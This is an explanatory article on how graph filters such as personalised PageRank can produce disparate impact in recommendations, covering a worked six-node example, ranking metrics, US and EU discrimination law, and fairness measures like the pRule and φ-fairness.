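# Disparate impact in graph-based recommendation: how it arises, whom it harms and how it is measured

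## How a graph filter turns a few known members into recommendations

A recommender system selects a few people or items from many and shows them to a user. Some recommenders use the links in a network (friendships, citations, joint purchases, dependencies between software packages) to suggest whatever is close to things already known to be relevant. These recommenders can have a disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. For example, women on a social network or papers from one research area can receive much lower scores than the rest, even when the system has no record of gender or research area.

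### Seeds, priors and scores

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. On a social network, the nodes are users and the links are friendships. A node's neighbours are the nodes it is linked to, and its degree is the number of those links.

The recommender starts from a few known members, called seed nodes, and looks for the rest of a target community, the set of nodes that share some trait of interest. *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2023) gives the example of social network users who have formed a group around a shared interest. The system scores every other user by closeness to the known members. It can then propose the high scorers as likely members, or recommend the group to them. The paper describes runs from only one or two seeds as commonplace.

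The protected group S is the set of nodes that a fairness check is meant to protect, such as women or people on one political side. Some of these nodes may belong to the target community and others may not. The scoring rule does not use S.

Each node starts with a number, its prior, usually 1 for a seed and 0 for everyone else. The list of all priors is q. Each node finishes with another number, its score (the technical papers say "posterior"), and the list of scores is r. A graph filter is the rule that leads from one to the other:

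r = Σ h_n W^n q, summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

W is a table with one row and one column per node, and its entry W[u, v] is the fraction of node v's value that passes to node u in one hop along a link. Each multiplication by W moves the values in q one hop, and h_n is the weight given to the values that arrive after exactly n hops. A node therefore scores high when many routes of heavily weighted lengths connect it to the seeds. Routes can revisit nodes, so value that leaves a seed can return to it.

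The word "filter" comes from signal processing. An audio filter adds up delayed copies of a sound, with a fixed weight for each delay. A graph filter adds up copies of a signal that have spread across the graph, with a fixed weight for each number of hops.

### Two ways to normalise W

Table A records the links, with 1 where two nodes share a link and 0 elsewhere. Using A directly would inflate the nodes' values, since a user with 500 friends would pass a full copy of their value to each friend. *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints* (Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the two usual remedies, both of which use D, the table with the nodes' degrees on its diagonal.

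Column normalisation sets W = A D^(−1). Each node splits its value equally among its neighbours, so the total stays the same after every hop. If the priors sum to 1, W^n q gives the probability of finding a random walker at each node after n steps.

Symmetric normalisation sets W = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which gives a link between nodes u and v the weight 1/√(d_u d_v), where d is the degree. The total no longer stays fixed, but if the graph's links run both ways, the eigenvalues of W (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain patterns of values) are real numbers between −1 and 1, which makes the filter much easier to analyse.

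With a single seed s, the symmetric score of node v is its column-normalised score times √(d_s/d_v). Symmetric normalisation therefore lowers the scores of nodes with many links relative to the random walk, so the choice of normalisation affects who ranks where.

### Hop weights: personalised PageRank and heat kernels

Personalised PageRank uses h_n = (1 − a)a^n for some a between 0 and 1. With column normalisation, it describes a walker who at each step follows a random link with probability a or jumps back to a seed with probability 1 − a. A node's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. Each extra hop multiplies the weight by a, and the mean number of hops is a/(1 − a), or 5.7 at a = 0.85.

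Heat kernels give routes of n hops the weight h_n = e^(−t) t^n / n!, where t is the average number of hops. Kloster and Gleich (2014) point out in *Heat Kernel Based Community Detection* that these weights shrink much faster than PageRank's as routes get longer. Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris, in *Applying Fairness Constraints on Graph Node Ranks under Personalization Bias*, describe a = 0.85 for PageRank and t = 3 for heat kernels as frequently used settings. With these settings, PageRank puts about 17% of its weight on routes longer than ten hops, while the heat kernel puts 0.03% there. The heat kernel also gives less weight to the starting point (5% against 15%) and gives the most weight to routes of two and three hops.

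Kloster and Gleich found that on large networks the heat kernel tended to produce smaller and tighter communities than PageRank, and that it recovered real communities more accurately but took slightly longer to run.

The original papers define α differently. *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning* (Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann, 2019) uses α for the probability of returning to the seeds, so its α = 0.15 is a = 0.85 here. Kloster and Gleich use α for the probability of carrying on, which is a here.

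### A six-node example

In an example graph of six nodes, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single link joins nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 3 and 4 therefore have degree 3, and the others have degree 2. Node 1 is the only seed, and nodes 4, 5 and 6 are the protected group. The filter is personalised PageRank with column normalisation and a = 0.85.

At zero hops, all the value is on node 1. After one hop, it is split equally between nodes 2 and 3. On the second hop, node 2 sends half of its 0.5 to node 1 and half to node 3, while node 3 sends a third of its 0.5 to each of nodes 1, 2 and 4. Node 4 is the first node in the second triangle to receive any value, and nodes 5 and 6 receive none until the third hop.

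| Hops | Weight | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.347 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Weighted sum, hops 0 to 3 | 0.478 | 0.211 | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Weighted sum, all hops | 1 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

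Four terms cover less than half of the total weight, so adding rows is a slow way to the answer. A shortcut exists. Multiplying the whole PageRank sum by aW reproduces the same sum without its first term, which means that the final scores must satisfy

r = aWr + (1 − a)q.

Software usually applies this rule over and over until the numbers stop moving. On a small graph one can solve it outright, as r = (1 − a)(I − aW)^(−1) q, where I is the identity table (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). For the six nodes the rule amounts to six equations:

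```
r1 = 0.15 + 0.85 (r2/2 + r3/3)
r2 = 0.85 (r1/2 + r3/3)
r3 = 0.85 (r1/2 + r2/2 + r4/3)
r4 = 0.85 (r3/3 + r5/2 + r6/2)
r5 = 0.85 (r4/3 + r6/2)
r6 = 0.85 (r4/3 + r5/2)
```

Nodes 5 and 6 occupy identical positions, so r5 = r6, and the fifth equation reduces to r5 = 0.493 r4. Substituting that into the fourth gives r4 = 0.488 r3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.425 (r1 − r2) = 0.15, so r1 = r2 + 0.105, and the second equation becomes r2 = 0.078 + 0.493 r3. Substituting these expressions into the third equation gives r3 = 0.111 + 0.557 r3, so r3 = 0.250. The other values are then r1 = 0.306, r2 = 0.201, r4 = 0.122 and r5 = r6 = 0.060.

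A recommender making two suggestions picks node 3, then node 2. It picks no protected node because all three score below the rest. Nodes 2 and 3 are both direct neighbours of the seed, but node 3 scores higher because it receives value from three neighbours and node 2 from two. With symmetric normalisation, node 3 drops to 0.204, barely ahead of node 2, which stays at 0.201. The heat kernel with t = 3 and column normalisation gives nodes 1 to 6 scores of 0.26, 0.25, 0.30, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Node 3 now scores higher than the seed because so little weight stays at the starting point.

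The example also illustrates the term "low-pass filter", which recurs in this literature. Klicpera and colleagues show that PageRank and heat kernels both preserve large-scale structure, such as clusters, and suppress fine detail, much as a low-pass audio filter keeps low notes and muffles high ones. Here the priors of nodes 1 and 2 differ by 1, but their scores differ by only 0.105. The prior totals of the two triangles also differ by 1, and their score totals differ by 0.516. The filter therefore removes most of the difference within a cluster and keeps about half of the difference between clusters. Klicpera and colleagues consider this smoothing a benefit because the links and node features of real graphs are often noisy, but they state that the method assumes linked nodes resemble each other.

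### Checking the ranking with AUC

To judge a ranking, researchers hide some known members of the community and look at where the filter places them. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It rests on two rates, both of which depend on a threshold θ above which a node counts as recommended:

- True positive rate: of the nodes that belong to the community, the fraction with scores at or above θ.
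- False positive rate: of the nodes that do not belong, the fraction with scores at or above θ.

As the threshold θ falls from the top score to the bottom, the true and false positive rates both rise from 0 to 1. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) proves that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 100%, and random scores give 50%.

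Suppose the hidden members in the six-node example are nodes 2 and 4, and nodes 3, 5 and 6 are non-members. The seed is excluded because its membership is already known. Nodes 2 and 4 each score higher than nodes 5 and 6 but lower than node 3, so the member scores higher in four of the six member and non-member pairs, which gives an AUC of 67%. At a threshold of 0.1, the filter recommends nodes 2, 3 and 4. Its true positive rate is 100%, since it recommends both members, and its false positive rate is one in three, since node 3 is the only non-member it recommends.

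Two papers central to this subject misprint these definitions. Krasanakis and colleagues in 2021, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos in 2023, write the true positive rate as the probability that a node is a member given that its score is high. That is precision, which in the example is two thirds at the same threshold. They reverse the false positive rate in the same way. As printed, the two rates would add up to 1 at every threshold, and the curve would be a straight falling line. This looks like a slip of notation, since both papers go on to interpret AUC in the standard way. The difference still matters because precision depends on how common members are in the network, as Sameni shows, while the correctly defined rates do not. The same scoring rule can have high precision on a large community and low precision on a small one, even if it ranks both equally well.

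AUC also combines all nodes into a single score. Sameni notes that a classifier can outperform another overall and still do worse on particular subgroups, so a good AUC is not evidence that a filter works well for the protected group.

### The sweep ratio

Node 3 outranked node 2 partly because well-connected nodes collect value from all over the graph. The sweep ratio corrects for this by dividing each node's score by the score the node would get if every node were a seed, with all priors equal to 1. That second score is in effect ordinary PageRank, a non-personalised measure of general importance.

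| Node | Score, node 1 as seed | Score, every node a seed | Sweep ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.876 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.876 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 1.248 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 1.248 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.876 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.876 | 0.069 |

Nodes 2 and 3 swap places in the ranking, so node 2 is now higher. With nodes 2 and 4 as the hidden members, this raises the AUC from 67% to 83%.

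The name comes from an older procedure for cutting a community out of a graph. Kloster and Gleich's version divides each node's score by its degree, sorts the nodes by the result, and adds them to a set one at a time in that order. After each addition it computes the set's conductance, which is the number of links leaving the set divided by the sum of degrees inside or outside it, whichever is smaller. The community is the set with the lowest conductance. In the six-node example, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5 and 6. The conductance is 1 for node 1 alone, 0.5 for the first two nodes, 1/7 for the first three and 0.5 for the first four, so the cut falls between the triangles.

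On real networks the gain in ranking quality can be small. In 2020, Krasanakis and colleagues tried to predict an anonymised education attribute on two Facebook friendship networks, one with 347 people and one with 170. They trained on between 10% and 30% of the nodes and used symmetric normalisation, which had given the higher AUC in preliminary runs. Personalised PageRank reached an AUC of 54% on the first network and 55% on the second, and the sweep ratio raised these to 55% and 58%. None of these figures is far above the 50% expected from guessing. The friendship links evidently carried little information about the attribute, so no choice of hop weights could have predicted it well from those links.

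### Where these filters are in use

Collaborative filtering, which recommends items from purchase and viewing histories, now includes a family of methods built on the formula above. Park and Shin (2026) describe the common design in *Memory Is No Longer a Bottleneck*. The nodes are items, and two items share a link when the same users have interacted with both. The priors are one user's history, with a 1 for each item that the user has bought or watched. The scores are Σ a_n P^n r_u, where P is the normalised table of item links, r_u is the user's history and the a_n are fixed hop weights. The sum in their design starts at one hop rather than zero, so an item gets no direct credit for already being in the history. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they need no training.

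The weak point is the size of P, which has a row and a column for every item. Park and Shin tried six earlier methods on a dataset of Amazon book purchases, and most ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB of main memory and 48 GB on its graphics card. Their own version avoids storing P and uses up to 5.74 times less memory.

Filters of this kind also compete with trained models on accuracy. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes GF-CF, a 2021 filter with a closed-form solution, as a strong baseline against trained systems that need much more computation. The two categories also overlap. *How Do Graph Signals Affect Recommendation* (2025) classes NGCF and LightGCN, two well-known trained recommenders, as low-pass graph filters.

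The other main use of personalised PageRank is in graph neural networks, which learn from both the features of nodes and the links between them. In the design relevant here, an ordinary neural network makes a first guess for each node from that node's own features, and PageRank then spreads the guesses along the links. The network's outputs replace the 0-and-1 priors. The best-known version is APPNP, from 2018. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) explains that APPNP uses symmetric normalisation and a fixed number of rounds, and that its propagation steps have no learnable parameters. Graph networks that repeatedly average over neighbours tend to make all nodes look alike, and the jump back to the start counters this. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) proves that APPNP's propagation cannot collapse in this way, however many rounds it runs, because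 each node keeps its own PageRank distribution.

Newer systems also use APPNP and personalised PageRank. *Structure-Guided Adaptive Propagation for Protein-Protein Interaction Site Prediction* (2026) applies APPNP to the amino acids in proteins and uses the protein's geometry to guide the propagation, instead of the original's preset coefficient. *Grad* (2025) uses personalised PageRank to add links to transaction networks before a fraud detector examines them.

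## What disparate impact means in law and in machine learning

Computer scientists borrowed the term "disparate impact" from US employment law. Under that law, a gap between groups like the one in the six-node example is grounds for a challenge, but whether it is unlawful also depends on why the employer uses the rule that causes it and whether another rule would work equally well.

### Treatment, impact and mistreatment

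The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law on job discrimination. The EEOC's *Assessing adverse impact in software, algorithms and artificial intelligence* distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral test disproportionately excludes a group and is not job related. Machine learning researchers usually apply "disparate impact" to the gap alone. They have also added a third term, disparate mistreatment, for unequal error rates. Suppose a social network suggests an engineers' group to its users:

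- Disparate treatment: the recommender uses gender, for example by lowering every woman's score by a fixed amount.
- Disparate impact: the recommender has no record of gender, but its seeds are mostly men with mostly male friends. It suggests the group to 30% of men and 10% of women.
- Disparate mistreatment: the network has 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of each are engineers. The recommender suggests the group to 20 men and 20 women, but reaches 16 of the male engineers and only 8 of the female ones.

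The mistreatment example has no disparate impact, since men and women receive the suggestion at the same rate. The six-node filter does have disparate impact at a threshold of 0.1, because it recommends both unprotected candidates but only one of the three protected ones, even though it finds the one hidden member in each group. Disparate impact is tested more often than error rates partly because the test requires only the recommendations and the group labels, while checking error rates also requires knowing who truly belongs to the community.

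### How a claim proceeds in US law

The doctrine began with Griggs v. Duke Power Co., which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined Black employees to its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for the other departments, and it introduced two aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 18% of Black men had diplomas. On similar tests, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed.

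The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it read Title VII, the act's employment section, as aimed at the consequences of a practice as well as the motive. Duke Power had not shown that either requirement was related to the work. Employees without a diploma were already performing satisfactorily in the departments that now required one.

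In 1989 the Court narrowed the doctrine in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio. The cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other staff mostly white, but the Court held that this comparison proved nothing until the workers identified the specific practice that caused it. The Court also made the workers carry the burden of persuasion on whether the practice had a business justification. Congress reversed that second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, lists the steps that a claim now follows:

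1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

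An employer might find candidates by running personalised PageRank on a professional network, with its current staff as seeds. At step one, a rejected woman would have to show that the filter itself, rather than a shortage of women in the profession, lowers women's chances. At step two, the employer would have to show that closeness to current staff is related to doing the job well. At step three, she might show that ranking by the sweep ratio finds equally good candidates with a smaller gap between women and men.

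Even the statistics at step one involve judgement. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters serving Brooklyn, whom an analyst could compare with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

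Suppose a company hires 100 of 200 male applicants and 70 of 200 female applicants. The rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio is 70% and the company falls short. It would have needed to hire 80 women to reach four-fifths. The ratio takes no account of sample size, however:

| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 70% | 1.0 |
| 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 70% | 3.0 |
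| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,300 of 10,000 | 86% | 9.9 |

By convention, a gap of more than about two standard errors is considered too large to be due to chance. The smallest employer fails the four-fifths rule even though chance could easily produce its gap, and the largest passes even though its gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

The Guidelines allow for both problems. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying, while a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or special recruiting made the pool of applicants unusual. Evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen also may not be enough to justify ranking people by their results. This matters for a graph filter because its output is a ranking.

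The result also depends on which outcome the ratio compares. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is high, at 92%, but women are rejected five times as often as men. Recommenders usually show the opposite pattern because they select very few candidates. If a recommender selects 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 50%, while the ratio of non-selection rates is 99%.

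### Executive Order 14281 and what followed

On April 23, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told every agency to give such enforcement low priority, and told the Attorney General to start repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. It also ordered reviews of pending cases, existing court settlements and state laws. Several agencies have since acted:

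- December 2025: the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its own Title VI rules.
- June 2026: the Transportation Department announced a similar step, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported.
- July 2026: the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
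- August 2026: the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of the theory, as Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported. The commission argued that cases without specific intent exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- October 2026: the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.

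The most far-reaching document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026, which concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will hire by race, and that the government may not push employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do. On this view, a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The opinion would let employers justify a practice by showing that it is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and it treats aptitude tests and background checks as job related unless someone shows otherwise.

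This is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Court ruled against an employer despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk of intent. It also relies on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited one section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Callais concerned voting, and the office itself extended it to hiring.

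The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Only Congress can repeal the 1991 text, and courts can still enforce it. Employers therefore face less risk from federal agencies, but applicants can still sue them.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose part of its official standing. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the EEOC's interpretive portions of the Guidelines, starting in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's summary notes that other agencies could continue to interpret and apply the Guidelines.

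In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) objects to the retreat because of automated hiring. She argues that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain, and that the doctrine applies the right test to any such tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Her point is strongest for systems like graph filters, which can produce a large gap that nobody intended and that a test for intent would therefore miss.

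### Indirect discrimination in European law

EU law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The directives set no fixed ratio for the disadvantage. The organisation using the rule must show that it is necessary, including why alternatives would not suffice, whereas under US law the complainant must identify a better practice. For race and sex, the EU rules cover goods and services as well as employment.

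European equality bodies have applied the concept to an algorithm that decides who sees which ads. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by gender in how Facebook delivered job ads, showing ads for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women and ads for stereotypically male jobs mainly to men. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about Facebook job ads later that year. Neither finding binds Meta as a court judgment would, but the cases are still the closest legal precedent for recommenders, because the harm came from how Facebook delivered the ads and not from the audiences advertisers chose.

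### How the 80% threshold became a fairness metric

Watkins and colleagues criticize computer scientists for using "disparate impact" to mean three things: a body of law, a court's or regulator's finding that someone has broken that law, and a ratio of two rates. They trace the ratio to a 2015 paper on certifying and removing disparate impact, which divides the minority's rate of favourable outcomes by the majority's and flags any result at or below 0.8. The original four-fifths rule instead compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. If 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority succeed, the 2015 ratio is 1.5 and isn't flagged, even though the majority's rate is only two-thirds of the minority's. The pRule avoids this problem by dividing the lower group's average score or selection rate by the higher group's.

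The 80% threshold spread through software. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested it. Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, but they found a data scientist who saw no threshold there and took the 80% from IBM's toolkit. Aequitas also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates, which the four-fifths rule has never covered. Two of the commercial products were aimed at finance, where different discrimination rules apply.

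A ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests. A developer who adjusts the data until the ratio reaches 80% has not shown that the system is lawful.

As a screening measure, though, the ratio has advantages. It is easy to compute and needs no information about who was truly qualified. It also measures the size of a gap, while a significance test measures how confident one can be that a gap exists. On a network with millions of users, almost any difference is statistically significant, so significance alone cannot separate trivial gaps from serious ones. The ratio is best used as the Guidelines describe, with a low value prompting a closer look, although the mathematics of networks gives no reason to set the threshold at 80%.

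### Correcting scores by group, and Ricci v. DeStefano

The obvious way to fix a low ratio is to raise the protected group's scores. This requires the system to use the group attribute, so a fix for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotions, and white candidates outperformed the others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose such a suit. The Court left open whether the Constitution would allow the city's action even with that evidence. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to settle the conflict between disparate impact and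 equal protection.

For an employer with a graph filter, multiplying women's scores by 1.3 to reach an 80% ratio would therefore carry an obvious legal risk. A change to the filter for everyone, such as different hop weights or the sweep ratio, is easier to defend. Ricci allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that all groups have a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, counts even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That position is in tension with step three of the statute, under which an employer can be liable for refusing a less disparate alternative. An employer can hardly identify such an alternative without comparing results by group.

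Other EEOC actions have made disparities riskier to correct and could make them harder to measure. In June 2026 the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the workforce reports that employers file with it.

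### Where the term is only an analogy

Papers, publication venues and software libraries have no legal protection against discrimination. If a filter gives papers in one research area an average score half that of other papers, their authors may lose readers and citations, but research area is not a protected characteristic and a citation recommender does not make employment decisions. For networks of such items, "disparate impact" is an analogy, and "protected group" means only the set of nodes that an analyst chose to check.

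Title VII often does not apply to recommendations in networks of people. It does not cover political affiliation, and it covers sex only in employment. A low ratio between the sexes in friend suggestions therefore does not violate it, while the same ratio in a tool that selects job candidates could support a claim. An analyst who applies the 80% threshold to friendships or citations has to justify it by the harm that a ratio below it would cause.

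## Parity of scores, for the whole network and for each user

Employers compute the pRule from selection rates, which requires a list of who got the job. A graph filter only gives each node a score, and another part of the system uses the scores to make recommendations. To apply the pRule to scores, an analyst has to assume something about how they turn into recommendations.

### A pRule for scores

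Krasanakis and colleagues made such an assumption in 2020 by treating scores as chances. Suppose the system recommends node v with probability Ω·r[v], where r[v] is the node's score and Ω is a positive number that is the same for all nodes. The analyst does not know Ω, because it depends on how many recommendations the system makes. If |V| is the number of nodes in the network and |S| the number of protected ones, the expected selection rates are

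p_S = Ω × (sum of scores in S) / |S|

p_S′ = Ω × (sum of scores outside S) / (|V| − |S|)

Ω multiplies both rates, so it cancels in the pRule, and what remains is the lower average score divided by the higher.

In the six-node example, the protected nodes 4, 5 and 6 have a total score of 0.242 and an average of 0.081. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 average 0.253. The pRule is therefore about 32%, and it stays there whatever the value of Ω:

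| Ω | Protected rate | Unprotected rate | pRule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 25.3% | 32% | 17 points |
| 3.26 | 26.4% | 82.4% | 32% | 56 points |

The second row uses the largest possible Ω, at which the seed's probability reaches 1. In their 2021 paper, Krasanakis and colleagues fix Ω at this value by dividing every score by the highest one. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave Ω unspecified, but the result is the same either way. pygrank, a Python library of graph filters, includes the measure as a ready-made function, and its documentation page *Fairness* applies it to a citation network.

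The last column of the table shows why these researchers prefer a ratio. An older measure, which Calders and Verwer proposed in 2010, takes the difference between the two selection rates, |p_S − p_S′|. Both measures identify the same cases of exact equality, but they can differ on how unequal two groups are. Rates of 0.8 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, while rates of 0.4 and 0.3 differ by 0.1, so the first pair looks twice as unfair by the older measure, although the pRule is 75% for both. Halving Ω turns the first pair into the second, so the difference partly measures how many recommendations the system makes.

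That argument depends on Ω being unknown. Once a system has made its recommendations, the selection rates are known, and the difference between them is the number of people per 100 who miss out in one group compared with the other, which is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second. An analyst with real selection rates therefore has good reason to look at both the difference and the ratio, but one with only scores should use the ratio.

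Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the pRule unchanged, but other transformations that preserve the ranking can change it. In the six-node example, squaring all the scores lowers the pRule among the five nodes other than the seed from 36% to 14%, even though a recommender that shows the top few nodes would still show the same ones. The pRule computed from scores can also differ from that of a short list. In the same example, a list of two contains no protected node, so its pRule is zero. The score version is most informative when the system uses scores as quantities, for example by sampling recommendations in proportion to them or by feeding them into a larger model, and less informative for ranked lists.

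### φ-fairness: a fixed share of the total

Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, set a target for the protected group's share of the total score instead of comparing averages. A filter is φ-fair if

sum of scores in S = φ × (sum of all scores)

for a chosen φ between 0 and 1. In the six-node example the protected share is 0.242. Half the nodes are protected, so equal treatment of the groups would mean a share of 0.5.

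Setting φ to the protected group's fraction of all nodes, |S|/|V|, is the same as requiring a pRule of 100%. Other values are possible too. An analyst might set φ above the group's size as a form of affirmative action, or somewhat below it to allow a tolerance like that of the four-fifths rule. To do the latter, one has to convert between the two measures. If the protected group has share φ, its average score is proportional to φ/|S|, and everyone else's is proportional to (1 − φ)/(|V| − |S|). When the protected group has the lower average, dividing gives

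pRule = φ(|V| − |S|) / ((1 − φ)|S|)

and solving for φ gives

φ = |S|·pRule / (|V| + |S|(pRule − 1)).

For the six nodes, a pRule of 0.32 gives a share of 3 × 0.32 / (6 − 3 × 0.68) = 0.242, as before. The table below shows the share that corresponds to an 80% pRule for groups of different sizes.

| Protected group's fraction of nodes | Share φ at 80% pRule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
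| 10% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 4.0% |

Setting the protected group's share of the total score at 80% of its share of nodes, instead of using the formula, gives a pRule below 80%, because whatever the group loses goes to the others and raises their average. For a group that makes up 20% of nodes, this shortcut gives a 16% share of the score and a pRule of only 76%. The error is largest for big groups and almost disappears for very small ones.

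The formula applies when the protected group has the lower average. If it has the higher average, the two groups swap places in it. For the 20% group, a pRule of at least 80% allows any share from 16.7% to 23.8%. A pRule threshold therefore allows a range of shares around parity, while φ-fairness requires an exact share.

Both criteria constrain only group totals, so scores can satisfy them while individuals fare badly. In *FairRARI*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) raised one group's share in a network of political books from 47% to a target of 90% by changing the finished scores as little as possible. The result was exactly φ-fair, but 37 of the 49 books in the other group ended up with a score of zero. Their own algorithm reached the same target with no zeros. Because φ-fairness allows both outcomes, they also propose a minimum score for individual nodes. The 90% target was extreme, and a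 target close to the original share would need far less redistribution.

### Targeted fairness

A network may contain many nodes that are irrelevant to the recommendation. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues give the example of a co-authorship network in which the analyst cares about the authors in one male-dominated field. Women could receive a share φ of the total score across the whole network even if the women in that field had very low scores.

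They therefore define a targeted version. If T is the set of nodes of interest, a filter is targeted φ-fair when

sum of scores in both S and T = φ × (sum of scores in T).

In the example, T is the set of authors in the field, and women in the field must receive the fraction φ of the field's total score. The condition does not restrict the size of that total, so a filter could give the whole field almost no score and still satisfy it.

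### Which nodes to count

The choice of T matters even when the analyst has no particular field in mind, because seeds are not candidates for recommendation. In the six-node example, leaving out the seed raises the pRule from 32% to 36%, because the seed is unprotected and has the highest score.

The change can be much larger when a seed is protected. Suppose the protected group were nodes 1, 5 and 6 instead. With the seed included, the protected average is 0.142 against 0.191 for the rest, and the pRule is 74%. Most of that apparent equality comes from the score of the seed, who has no use for the recommendation. Without the seed, the protected average drops to 0.060 and the pRule to 31%.

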